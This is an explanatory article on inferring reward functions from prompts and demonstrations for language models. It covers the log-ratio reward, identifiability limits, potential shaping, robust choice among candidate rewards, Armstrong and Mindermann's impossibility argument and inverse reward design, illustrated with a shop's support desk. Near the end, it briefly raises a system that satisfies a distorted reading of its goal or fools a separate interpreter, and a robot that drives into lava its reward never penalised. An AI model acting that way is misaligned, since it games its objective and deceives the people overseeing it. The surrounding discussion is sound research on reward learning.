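# Inferring a reward function from a prompt or a set of demonstrations

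## What it means to turn a prompt into a reward

Inferring a reward from a prompt or a set of example answers means finding a scoring rule that accounts for how the prompt or examples change what a language model writes. The rule takes a question and an answer and returns a number. A developer can use that number to train a model or to choose among several answers. They can also examine the rule to learn what kinds of answers the prompt makes more likely.

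Given an input x, such as a customer's question, a language model assigns each possible response y a probability π(y|x). It builds the response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and π(y|x) is the product of the probabilities of those tokens. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from scores called rewards, such a rule for choosing responses is a policy. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, Sun and van der Schaar (2025) define the state as the text so far and the action as the next token, which is appended to the text. Only the reward is missing. A paragraph does not end in a win or a loss, as a game of Go does, so someone has to construct the reward from data.

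A prompt is text that a user or developer adds to the input x to change the response y. It may contain instructions, background facts, a persona or examples. A demonstration is an example of a desired response to a given input. Models adapt to examples in their context without any change to their weights, an ability called in-context learning. If c is the prompt or the demonstrations, the prompted model is π(y|x,c). The same model without c is the reference model, π_ref(y|x), and the effect of c is the difference between the two.

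Suppose a shop runs its support desk on a language model, and the prompt tells the model to answer customers in the manner of a few sample replies. The samples are all short and polite, and they all cite company policy. The model writes replies of the same kind. The samples fit several possible aims equally well. The shop may have wanted brevity because its customers read on their phones, courtesy because it had received a run of complaints, or replies that stick to policy because an agent once promised a refund the shop did not owe.

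A reward function scores responses to an input, giving higher scores to the responses that are more wanted. It can be as simple as a line of code that counts words. A reward model is a network trained to compute a reward function. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual way to make one. People see two responses to the same input and pick the better one. The developer assumes that the probability of picking y₁ over y₂ is exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the unknown rewards, and adjusts the network until its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The support desk has only examples of what to do, not comparisons. Inverse reinforcement learning is the study of how to infer a reward from behaviour that is assumed to pursue it.

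The task is to take a prompt or a set of demonstrations and find a reward function such that a model trained on it, without the prompt, behaves as wanted. *Language Model Inversion*, by Morris, Zhao and colleagues, addresses a different problem, which is reconstructing the wording of a hidden prompt from a model's next-token probabilities. The shop already has the wording but lacks a statement of its purpose.

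Reward inference is older than language models. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) set out to extract a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. A key issue they identified was that many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. Later methods added assumptions to narrow the set. Maximum-entropy methods, from 2008, assumed that the expert chooses better actions more often but does not always choose the best, and adversarial methods, from 2016, used a classifier to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the learner's. A related approach, inverse reward design, treats a designer's written goal as evidence of the goal they had in mind. Cai, Li and colleagues (2024) brought these lines of work together for language models in *On the Transformations across Reward Model, Parameter Update, and In-Context Prompt*, which described prompts, rewards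 and changes to a model's weights as interchangeable, with each convertible into the others.

### Why want an explicit reward

The shop could stop using its prompt without writing down a reward. It could use supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts the model's weights to make the sample replies more probable. It could also train the model to imitate how it behaves with the prompt, and *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) describes a method for doing so. The model writes a response without the context, and training then adjusts the weights to move its token probabilities towards those that a model with the context assigns to the same response. An explicit reward takes extra work, so it has to offer something these methods don't.

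One possible advantage of a reward is that the model can train on its own outputs. Fine-tuning trains the model only on the expert's text, but in use the model continues text it wrote itself. A small mistake can put it in a situation that no demonstration covers, where it makes more mistakes. A reward avoids this because it can score whatever the model writes. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the source of the text matters. The teacher was the model with a demonstration in its context, and the student was the same model without one. The student learned from the teacher's probabilities on the student's own responses. On questions about natural disasters that happened after the model's training data ended, the student got 89% fully right, against 80% for fine-tuning. On indirect questions, which depended on the new facts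 without naming them, it got 98%, against 80% for fine-tuning. On a separate tool-use task, a student that learned from a fixed set of the same teacher's outputs did worse, so a good teacher alone does not explain the gain. The method used about 2.5 times as much computation as fine-tuning.

These results favour training on the model's own outputs, but they offer little support for learning a separate reward, since Shenfeld and colleagues never built one. Their reward is only a comparison between two versions of a model. The most direct evidence for a separate reward comes from Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They learned a reward from worked solutions to arithmetic, medical and general science problems and used it in several ways. Training with this reward beat fine-tuning in seven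 of nine combinations of model and dataset. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, solved 85.8% of grade-school arithmetic problems at the first attempt when trained with the reward, against 70.1% with fine-tuning.

That count somewhat overstates the method's success. Fanconi and colleagues tried three versions of the reward, which differed in how many tokens of a solution received a score, and took the best version for each combination. They also treated a solution by the model as good if its final answer matched the expert's. For arithmetic, this is close to having an answer key. The support desk has no equivalent, because two good replies to a customer may not share a single sentence.

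The other uses are harder to get from fine-tuning. A developer can use a reward to rerank responses by sampling several from a model and keeping the one that scores highest, without further training. In experiments by Fanconi and colleagues, choosing the best of 16 responses this way raised accuracy by up to 17.4 percentage points. The same reward, read token by token, located the step where a solution went wrong with up to 86.1% accuracy.

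A separate reward can also be inspected, though how easily depends on its form. A neural network that returns a number is hardly easier to read than the model it scores. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by having a language model search for a reward, written as program code, that reproduces an expert's preferences among actions. People can read and check that code. If the shop's recovered reward were a word counter, for example, a reader would quickly see that it measured only brevity and left out the rest. However, *GRACE* was tested on simulated robots, a grid world and Android phone tasks, where a program can check whether an action succeeded more easily than it can check whether a reply is courteous.

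Finally, a reward can remain useful after the model it came from is replaced. In *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malomgré and Simoens (2026) coin the term "Alignment Waste" for safety training that exists only in one model's weights, where nobody can correct it without retraining or transfer it to a successor. They propose learning the reward separately, then auditing and patching it on its own. Their position paper reports no trial of the full scheme, but the narrower claim that rewards can be reused has some experimental support. Fanconi and colleagues' rewards transferred to other tasks and models in most of the settings they tried.

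Fine-tuning and learning a reward are less distinct than this list suggests. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions, fine-tuning on demonstrations is equivalent to a form of inverse reinforcement learning and implicitly learns a reward for every token. Extracting that reward from the fine-tuned model relies on a short piece of algebra.

### How a change in probabilities becomes a reward

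Suppose a developer trains a model only to maximize the expected value of a reward r(x,y). Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain that the best policy under this objective puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, so the model always gives the same answer. This would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, and few people would want such a model.

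The standard remedy is KL-regularised training, which subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The penalty is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a given input x, the developer maximises

J(π) = Σ π(y|x) r(x,y) − β Σ π(y|x) log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

where both sums run over all responses y. The first sum is the expected reward and the second is the KL divergence. The number β sets how much reward it takes to justify a given departure from the reference model.

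To find the best policy, write r(x,y) as β log exp(r(x,y)/β) and combine the two sums:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y|x) log( π(y|x) / ( π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) ) )

The expression π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) is nearly a probability distribution over responses, except that it need not add up to 1. Let Z(x) be its total over all y. Dividing by Z(x) gives a proper distribution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

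In terms of π*, the objective becomes

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the maximum is at π = π*. At the optimum, training on a reward therefore reweights the reference model, multiplying each response's probability by a factor that grows with its reward. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

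The same equation also runs backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives the form that Rafailov and colleagues made the basis of their method:

r(x,y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

The last term depends only on the input, so it shifts the scores of all responses to a question equally and does not affect which response is better. This is one source of ambiguity in any recovered reward. Dropping the term and setting β to 1 leaves the log-ratio reward, which is the log-probability of a response under the prompted model minus its log-probability under the reference model.

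This last step treats the prompted model as π*, the result of KL-regularised training, even though it was made by writing a prompt. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that one can take any two language models, call one the starting point and the other the optimum, and pretend that training the first on a reward produced the second. Because the algebra works for any such pair, the fact that it yields a reward is no evidence that whoever wrote the prompt wanted what the reward favours.

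Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether the pretence is reasonable. Their base model picked the correct software tool for 42% of requests, and for 100% when it had a demonstration in its context. With the demonstration, the model also stayed closer to the base model than a fine-tuned model did (a KL divergence of 0.68, against 1.26), as expected of an optimum under a KL penalty. But each demonstration answered the same request the model was given. The shop's samples answer other customers' questions, so its prompted model has to infer more. Models differ in how well they do this. On science questions in the same study, a model with 3 billion parameters learned too poorly from its context for the method to match fine-tuning, but with a 14-billion-parameter model the method beat fine-tuning by seven points.

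### Three replies to one customer

A customer asks the support desk whether the shop will take back an opened kettle. Suppose that only three replies are possible. Reply A is long and brusque and mentions no policy. Reply B is of middling length, civil enough, and alludes vaguely to "our rules". Reply C is short and courteous and cites the returns policy. With β equal to 1, the probabilities with and without the prompt give these rewards:

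| Reply | Probability without the prompt | Probability with the prompt | Ratio | Reward (log of the ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.92 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.92 |

The prompt makes Reply A less likely, so A's reward is negative, and it makes Reply C more likely, so C's reward is positive. Reply B has a probability of 0.3 both with and without the prompt, so its reward is zero.

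Running the calculation forwards confirms the rewards. Multiplying each probability without the prompt by the exponential of its reward gives 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. These add up to 1, so Z(x) is 1 and the extra term vanishes. The prompted probabilities also maximize the objective, as expected from the derivation. Their expected reward and penalty are both 0.27, for a total of zero. A model that keeps its old probabilities has no penalty, but its expected reward is −0.27. A model that always gives Reply C has a reward of 0.92 and a penalty of 1.61, for a total of −0.69.

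The β used in training changes the strength of the prompt's effect. If the developer keeps these rewards but trains with β at 0.5, the three probabilities become about 0.05, 0.18 and 0.77, which exaggerates the effect. With β at 2, they become 0.34, 0.32 and 0.34, and much of the effect is gone.

The same rewards can also train a different model. Suppose it gives Replies A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Training it on these rewards, with β at 1, changes the probabilities to about 0.30, 0.38 and 0.32. Reply C becomes about three times as likely as before, but Reply B is now the most likely because the model gave C such a low probability to begin with. The rewards carry over the direction in which the prompt shifts the probabilities, but the final probabilities also depend on the model's starting ones.

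The replies get shorter, more courteous and more explicit about policy from A to C, so the rewards of −0.92, 0 and 0.92 would be the same whichever of these qualities the shop wanted.

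## Which rewards the same behaviour cannot tell apart

If every reply to the kettle question earns a reward of zero, a model that always writes Reply A and a model that always writes Reply C both get the highest possible expected reward. A constant reward is consistent with anything the shop might do, so we can't use it to learn what the shop wants. Ng and Russell named this problem degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They proposed choosing, among the rewards that make the observed behaviour optimal, one under which that behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This rules out the constant reward and is easy to compute, but it is only a heuristic, because a shop may care just a little about the difference between two replies.

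In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) argue that the constant reward has misled researchers into thinking that behaviour can never identify a reward. A reward is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would single it out. Whether a reward is identifiable depends on how we assume it produces behaviour, and a constant reward explains all behaviour only if the demonstrator maximises reward and nothing else.

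### What the KL penalty rules out

Under KL-regularised training, the best policy is the reference model reweighted by exp(r/β). If r is the same for every response, the reweighting cancels out and leaves the reference model unchanged. For the kettle question, a constant reward therefore implies probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The prompted model's probabilities are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, so the constant reward is wrong.

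The penalty helps because the probabilities then show how far apart the replies' scores are. Without it, a shop that always picks Reply C shows only that C scores at least as high as A and B. If two rewards produce the same policy from the same reference model with the same β, they can differ only in the β log Z(x) term, which is the same for every response to a given input. Rafailov and colleagues treat such rewards as equivalent and point out that human comparisons cannot distinguish them either, since the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores.

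Kim and colleagues prove a similar result for maximum-entropy models, in which the demonstrator values variety in its behaviour as well as reward. The behaviour identifies the total reward of each sequence of actions, up to a constant for each starting point, as long as the outcome of every action is certain. Text generation meets this condition, because adding a given token to a given text always produces the same longer text. The result can fail when outcomes are random. In one of their examples, every action sends the agent to a random place. The agent cannot choose to go to a place with a high reward, so it behaves as it would if all places were worth the same.

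### Five rewards for three replies

These results assume that the developer knows the reference model and β, but a prompt doesn't specify either. The table below shows five rewards for the kettle replies. Training on any of them, from the reference model and with the β in its row, gives the prompted model's probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5.

| Reward | A | B | C | Reference probabilities | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
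| Log-ratio reward | −0.92 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 1 |
| The same plus 5 | 4.08 | 5 | 5.92 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 1 |
| The same, doubled | −1.83 | 0 | 1.83 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 2 |
| Uniform reference | −0.51 | −0.11 | 0.41 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1 |
| Courteous reference | 0.69 | 0 | −0.18 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 1 |

Adding 5 to every score does not change the ranking of the three replies, but it makes scores for different questions incomparable. Suppose another customer asks when the shop opens. The model gives a short, polite, correct answer with probability 0.9 without the prompt and 0.95 with it, so the log-ratio reward of that answer is only 0.05, while Reply C gets 0.92. The shop may be equally happy with both answers, but the opening-hours answer scores lower because the model was already very likely to give it without the prompt. Some developers shift the rewards so that they average zero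 for each question, but this does not make scores comparable across questions.

Doubling both the rewards and β leaves the policy unchanged, because the policy depends only on the ratio r/β. Someone who trains a model on a reward chooses β, but nobody chooses it for a prompted model, and the prompt does not determine which scale is right. The scale matters when the developer combines the recovered reward with another one. If Reply C also promises a refund and the shop deducts one point for that, C falls to −0.08 on the original scale, just below Reply B. On the doubled scale it falls only to 0.83 and stays well ahead.

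The choice of reference model can distort the inferred reward more. With a uniform reference, which gives every reply the same probability, the reward is the log-probability under the prompted model plus a constant. Everything the model does, including writing grammatical English, then counts as an effect of the prompt. The courteous reference reverses the ranking. It already writes Reply C 60% of the time, and the prompt lowers that probability, so under the log-ratio the drop counts as evidence against short, courteous replies. The prompted model is the same in these rows. A developer has to choose which model to use as the baseline, and a model with no instructions, a model with standard instructions and a raw model before any fine-tuning may all give different answers.

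Replies that neither model produces raise a separate problem. If the reference model gives a reply a probability of exactly zero, its reward can be anything, since zero times any factor is still zero. Language models rarely assign an exact zero, but tiny probabilities cause much the same problem in practice. Suppose Reply D repeats the heading of the returns policy forty times. If its probability is 10⁻⁴⁰ without the prompt and 10⁻³⁸ with it, its log-ratio reward is 4.6, five times that of Reply C. Training with β at 1 does no harm, because Reply D ends up with a probability of 10⁻³⁸. But a developer who searches for the highest-scoring reply would choose D because of a difference in probability that never affected what customers saw.

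### Dividing the score among the tokens

So far each reply has had a single score. Many training methods score every token instead, and there are many ways to divide a total score among a reply's tokens.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations*, by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), describes which changes to step-by-step rewards leave the optimal policy unchanged. Potential-based shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount on future reward and Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state. This never changes which policy is optimal. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, without more knowledge of the environment, no other change is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy, apart from rescaling by a positive number.

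In text generation, the state is the text so far, and γ is usually 1, meaning no discount. When the added terms are summed over a reply, the intermediate values of Φ cancel, leaving Φ at the end minus Φ at the start. If Φ is zero for finished replies, the total reward for every reply to the same question changes by the same amount.

Reply C has a courteous opening, a citation of the returns policy and a sign-off. One way to divide its score of 0.92 among these parts gives all of it to the sign-off. A potential of 0 at the start, 0.5 after the opening, 0.8 after the citation and 0 at the end changes the three scores to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.12. Potentials of −1 after the opening and 2 after the citation change them to −1, 3 and −1.08. The total is 0.92 each time, but the last division makes the courteous opening seem harmful.

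However rich the data, behaviour identifies a step-by-step reward only up to a potential. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits this result to Magnac and Thesmar, who published it in 2002 while studying how to estimate people's preferences from their choices. Kim and colleagues' analysis helps explain why text is a hard case. They treat the score of each step as an unknown and the total for each route as an equation. A robot can cross the same square of a floor by many routes, and comparing the totals may reveal what the square is worth. A piece of text can be reached by only one route, its own tokens in order, so there are always more unknown token scores than totals, except when replies are a single token long.

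*RED* (2024) uses this freedom to spread a reward model's score for a whole response over its tokens, which gives the model being trained more frequent feedback without changing the optimal policy. The log-ratio reward can also be divided among tokens, with each token getting the logarithm of its own probability ratio. *From $r$ to $Q^*$* (2024) interprets this token reward as the optimal advantage, which is how much better a token is than what the best policy could expect from that point on. This division is a sensible convention, but the same paper proves that token rewards related by a potential lead to the same preferences between complete responses. So when Fanconi and colleagues used token scores to locate mistakes in worked solutions, their success depended partly on how their method divided the reward.

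### When the ambiguity matters

Nobody needs to resolve all of this ambiguity. For example, a developer who wants to rank replies to one question can ignore the constant. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) gives a general test for which ambiguities can be ignored.

They describe a data source as a function f from rewards to data. For the kettle question, f takes a reward and returns the probabilities of the three replies. Two rewards belong to the same class if f gives the same data for both, and a learner with unlimited data can find the right class but not the right member of it. They describe the intended use as another function, g, from rewards to whatever the developer wants to compute. The use tolerates the ambiguity if, for every pair of rewards,

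f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

In other words, no class may contain two rewards that lead to different results.

With the reference model and β fixed, reward functions in the same class differ only by a constant for each question, so choosing the best of 16 replies to a customer's question passes the test. Sending the day's ten worst replies to a supervisor fails because it compares replies to different questions. Adding 5 to the scores for kettle questions would change the supervisor's list without changing the prompted model.

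If we are also uncertain about the reference model, training a new model fails too. The model in the earlier example started with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the log-ratio reward moved it to about 0.30, 0.38 and 0.32. The reward from the courteous reference instead moves it to 0.76, 0.19 and 0.05, making the brusque reply more common, even though both rewards account perfectly for the same prompted model.

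Skalse and colleagues work out the classes for many kinds of data and find that noisy data can be more informative than perfect data. A person who always picks the better of two responses reveals only how they rank the responses. If the person makes mistakes, and makes them more often when two responses are close in value, the rate of mistakes also reveals how far apart the responses are. This depends on the mistakes following the assumed formula exactly and on seeing each comparison many times. The KL assumption lets us extract information from a prompted model's probabilities in much the same way, with the same risk that the assumed formula does not hold exactly.

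A common goal is to compute an optimal policy and use it in the environment where the data came from. Skalse and colleagues found that the ambiguity of most data sources does no harm for this purpose. An exception is error-free comparisons in environments with random outcomes, because a ranking of outcomes alone does not show whether a safe, middling result is better than a gamble.

### Moving to a new situation

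Two rewards that predict the same behaviour in one environment can predict different behaviour when the environment changes. Suppose the support desk offers store credit, and half of its customers accept while the other half complain. One candidate reward gives zero for either response, and another gives 1 for an acceptance and −1 for a complaint. The offer has an expected reward of zero under both, so they predict the same behaviour. If the shop then opens in a country where nine in ten customers complain, the offer's expected reward is still zero under the first but −0.8 under the second.

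Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever a new environment responds differently from the old one, you can choose any expected values for the available actions there, and some reward will produce them while still fitting the old data perfectly. The result requires rewards that can depend on what happens after an action, as in the store-credit example. It does not affect a single reply, since adding tokens to a text works the same way everywhere. It becomes relevant when a reward covers whole conversations, because the customer is then part of the environment.

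Knowing an agent's reward may not be enough to predict what it will do in a new environment. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes that an observer sees an AI system's decisions and rewards, and that the system correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in its training environment. The observer doesn't know the system's world model, which is its internal account of what causes what.

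Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments for a disease that blood pressure also influences. They construct two world models that agree on every outcome seen in training. For patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level, the expected results of the two treatments are 0.2 and 0.8 under one world model, and 0.8 and 0.4 under the other. The observer cannot know which treatment the system would choose for these patients.

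Bellot and colleagues also derive a condition under which an observer can at least rule out a decision. The condition is easier to meet when the new circumstances were common in training. In the medical example, 40% of patients naturally had that blood pressure, and this was not enough to rule out either treatment. The limit applies to an agent that always makes the decision it judges best, so a less competent agent is unlikely to be easier to predict.

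### If the assumed link between reward and behaviour is wrong

All of these classes depend on a behavioural model, an assumption about how reward produces behaviour. If that assumption is wrong, the true reward may not be in the recovered class. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove necessary and sufficient conditions on how far a demonstrator may depart from each of the standard behavioural models without leading to faulty conclusions about the reward. A developer can therefore use an imperfect model of the demonstrator, provided its errors meet these conditions.

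Both kinds of mistake can happen at the support desk. If the developer sets β to 1 when it should be 2, the recovered rewards are half as large as they should be, but their order is correct. Now suppose the shop's samples were short only because its old contact form had a limit of 300 characters. If the developer assumes the shop could have written longer replies, they will infer a preference for brevity that the shop never had. Skalse and Abate review earlier work which found that mistakes about which options the demonstrator had can be catastrophic for reward inference.

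People also depart systematically from the standard models. Most methods assume exponential discounting, in which each further step of delay reduces a reward's value by the same proportion. Hyperbolic discounting, in which value drops steeply at first and more slowly later, fits the psychological evidence better. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate the difference with a gym membership. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising −16, and the benefits afterwards 30. With weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3 on the three steps, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so the person joins. Once they have joined, exercising is the immediate step and the rest of the plan is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so they go home without exercising.

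An observer who assumes exponential discounting might infer that someone who pays for a gym and never uses it values the payment itself. Correcting the assumption doesn't fully solve the problem. Skalse and Abate prove that when an agent discounts in any non-exponential way, its behaviour does not generally contain enough information to identify the correct optimal policy. This is worse than the usual ambiguity, which most often leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

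### Acting without knowing which reward is right

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, see two drawbacks in the test of Skalse and colleagues. The test is often hard to check, and it gives only a yes or a no, so a use of the learned reward fails even if the rewards in a class lead to almost equally good results. Lazzati and Metelli propose measuring how much the results suffer instead.

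They call the set of rewards that fit the evidence the feasible set. For each use they define a loss L(r,x), the cost of choosing x if r turns out to be the true reward. Most existing methods take an arbitrary reward from the feasible set and act as if it were true. Lazzati and Metelli would choose the x whose largest loss over the feasible set is smallest:

x* = argmin over x of ( max over feasible r of L(r,x) )

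The remaining worst-case loss measures how uninformative the evidence is for that use. If this loss is too high, the developer needs more evidence or has to accept a weaker guarantee.

Suppose the shop's samples leave three candidate rewards, for brevity, courtesy and sticking to policy, and a new customer's question has three possible replies:

| Reply | Brevity | Courtesy | Policy | Largest loss | Average score |
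|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and rude, no policy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Long and courteous, cites policy | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Middling in every way | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

A developer who happened to pick the brevity reward would send the short, rude reply and lose a full point if the shop cared about courtesy. The robust choice is the middling reply, which never loses more than 0.4. Averaging the candidates would favour the long reply instead, but only because courtesy and policy count as two candidates. If the developer had treated them as one quality, the middling reply would win with an average of 0.6, against 0.5 for each of the others. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli) uses a central point of the candidate rewards to carry an expert's behaviour over to new environments.

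When the developer wants to output a reward rather than choose a reply, the robust answer is the centre of the feasible set. This centre may lie outside the set, so the safest reward to output may be one that does not fit the evidence.

The robust approach protects only against rewards in the feasible set, so it can fail if the behavioural model is wrong. The candidate rewards must also share a scale, so Lazzati and Metelli require them all to lie between 0 and 1. If courtesy were worth ten times as much to the shop as brevity, the losses in the table would change, and so might the choice. Their algorithm covers only one use, judging how much better one policy is than another, and they tested it in a proof-of-concept experiment. For language models, the feasible set would contain an enormous number of rewards, and finding the worst case among them would be hard.

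### Separating what someone wants from their mistakes

Skalse and colleagues take the behavioural model as given. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that one cannot learn the behavioural model and the reward together from the data, even by preferring simple explanations.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" describes a person as a pair (p, R). R is the reward, and p is a planner, a function that turns a reward into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's skill, habits and biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). Any reward is compatible with any behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces that behaviour. Unlike the ambiguities above, this one may remain even if the observer watches the person in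 many different environments.

This ambiguity also matters in practice. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever policy an agent adopts to try to help, some reward compatible with the observed behaviour makes that policy at least half as bad as the worst possible case.

Three of the compatible explanations are especially crude. For the support desk they would be:

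- The shop wants nothing, and writes short, polite replies out of pure habit.
- The shop wants to write exactly the words it wrote, for their own sake, and does so perfectly.
- The shop wants to avoid writing those words and always does the opposite of what it wants.

A sensible observer would prefer a fourth explanation, in which the shop wants satisfied customers and its staff sometimes make mistakes. Simplicity is not a reason to prefer it. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of something. Any explanation has to generate the behaviour, so it cannot be much simpler than the behaviour. Each crude explanation takes only a few extra lines of code to build from the behaviour, so it is close to the simplest possible.

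A similar argument applies to the sensible explanation. If the reward is negated and the planner is changed to negate whatever reward it receives, the two changes cancel and the behaviour stays the same. This adds only a few lines of code, so simplicity cannot distinguish a shop that wants satisfied customers from one that wants angry customers and consistently fails to anger them. The log-ratio reward has the same weakness. Setting β to −1 turns the kettle rewards into 0.92, 0 and −0.92, and the prompted model is then described as favouring low scores. The probabilities allow either sign, and developers take β to be positive because they assume that the prompt's author was trying to get what they wanted.

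These results assume a programming language in which basic operations, such as negation, are short to write, since one could invent a language in which the true explanation had a one-character name. It is only a conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the crude ones. In support, Armstrong and Mindermann point out how detailed a full account of human error would have to be. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An explanation that separates preferences from errors has to include the size of each such effect. They add that people disagree, across cultures and even with their own earlier judgements, about what counts as an error. This evidence is only suggestive, but the argument from negation does not need it, because even if the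 sensible explanation were the simplest of all, its opposite would be almost as simple.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what mistakes they tend to make, and that people did not learn these assumptions from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions.

Stuart Russell questioned how much the result matters in practice, since it would be absurd to suggest that Garry Kasparov was trying to lose when he won a game against the chess computer Deep Blue in 1997. Armstrong agreed about Kasparov but replied that he had sometimes won by accident when trying to lose to his young daughter at chess. An observer can't tell from the moves alone whether the winner was trying to win.

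Armstrong later suggested that language models could supply the missing assumptions, because they learn from text in which people explain one another's behaviour. He described two matches to GPT-3, an early large language model. In one, Kasparov played a computer for $700,000. In the other, he played his daughter for the same sum in Monopoly money. GPT-3 answered that Kasparov definitely wanted to win the first match, but in the second he more likely wanted his daughter to enjoy the game. The theorem still holds, because the extra assumptions come from the training text, not the moves.

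One reader of the proposal reported that a version of GPT-3 trained on human feedback gave the same sensible answers, whereas the original version gave a wide range of unhelpful ones. Some of the assumptions may therefore come from the developer's choice of feedback, and feedback from a different group of people might have instilled different ones. Another reader doubted that text contains many accurate statements of the form "she did this, so her goal must be that". He suggested using the model to predict behaviour from a stated goal instead, and then searching for goals that predict what the person did. This would require goals that can be put into words, and several goals might still predict the same behaviour.

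Armstrong worried that a system pursuing a goal stated in words, such as human flourishing, might find it easier to satisfy a distorted reading of the words than the intended one. One reader replied that this could happen only if the system also controlled how the words were interpreted. Armstrong answered that a system separate from the interpreter could still fool it.

A language model's assumptions would probably be enough to rule out crude explanations of the support desk's behaviour, such as that the shop wants angry customers but fails to get them, because hardly any text describes such a shop. Those assumptions are less likely to settle whether this particular shop cares most about brevity, courtesy or policy, because each is a common priority for a shop.

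## Modelling how a prompt reflects what its author wants

A developer can use the shop's choice of words in the support desk's prompt as evidence of what the shop wants, but only by assuming something about how people choose prompts. This assumption is an observation model, which gives the probability that an author with a particular reward in mind would write a particular prompt or demonstration.

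A prompt is only evidence about the reward its author has in mind, because authors write what works in the cases they think of. Suppose the shop's manager tries a prompt on a dozen ordinary questions and edits it until the replies look right. The model tends to ramble, and only the instruction "use at most 40 words" gets its replies down to the 80 words the manager wants. Anyone who took the prompt literally would infer a target of 40 words, half the length the manager wants. The manager also never thought of a customer whose kettle gives electric shocks and who needs a longer reply with safety advice.

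### Inverse reward design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) studies the same problem in reward functions that engineers write by hand. In its example, an engineer called Alice builds a robot that has to reach a target across lawns and dirt paths. She writes a reward for getting there quickly and staying off the grass. She doesn't consider that the robot might meet lava, so her reward has no penalty for it, and a robot that maximizes the reward as written may drive into it.

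Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the written reward as an observation about the true one. They assume that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour that is good, by the designer's true standards, in the environment the designer was thinking of. If r is the true reward, r̃ the written one and M the training environment, then

P(r̃ | r, M) = exp( β · E[ r(ξ) ] ) / Z(r)

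where ξ is the robot's route when it pursues r̃ in M, and E[r(ξ)] is the average true reward of such routes. Z(r) adds up the same exponential over every reward the designer might have written, so that the probabilities total 1. The number β measures how good the designer is at choosing. At zero the designer picks at random, and a very large β means they almost always pick the best option. It is unrelated to the β that sets the strength of the KL penalty. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each candidate for the true reward:

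P(r | r̃, M) ∝ P(r̃ | r, M) · P(r)

Alice's training map contains no lava, so two possible true rewards that differ only in how they value lava give the same score to every route on that map. Both therefore make her written reward equally likely. The robot learns a lot about grass from her written reward, but its beliefs about lava stay at the prior P(r).

The robot in the experiments acted on this uncertainty by sampling rewards from the posterior and choosing a route that did well under the worst of them. It entered lava less often than a robot that took the written reward literally. This held even when the robot had no lava detector and recognised terrain only through 50 noisy measurements. All the methods did worse when the designer defined the reward on the output of a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for the target.

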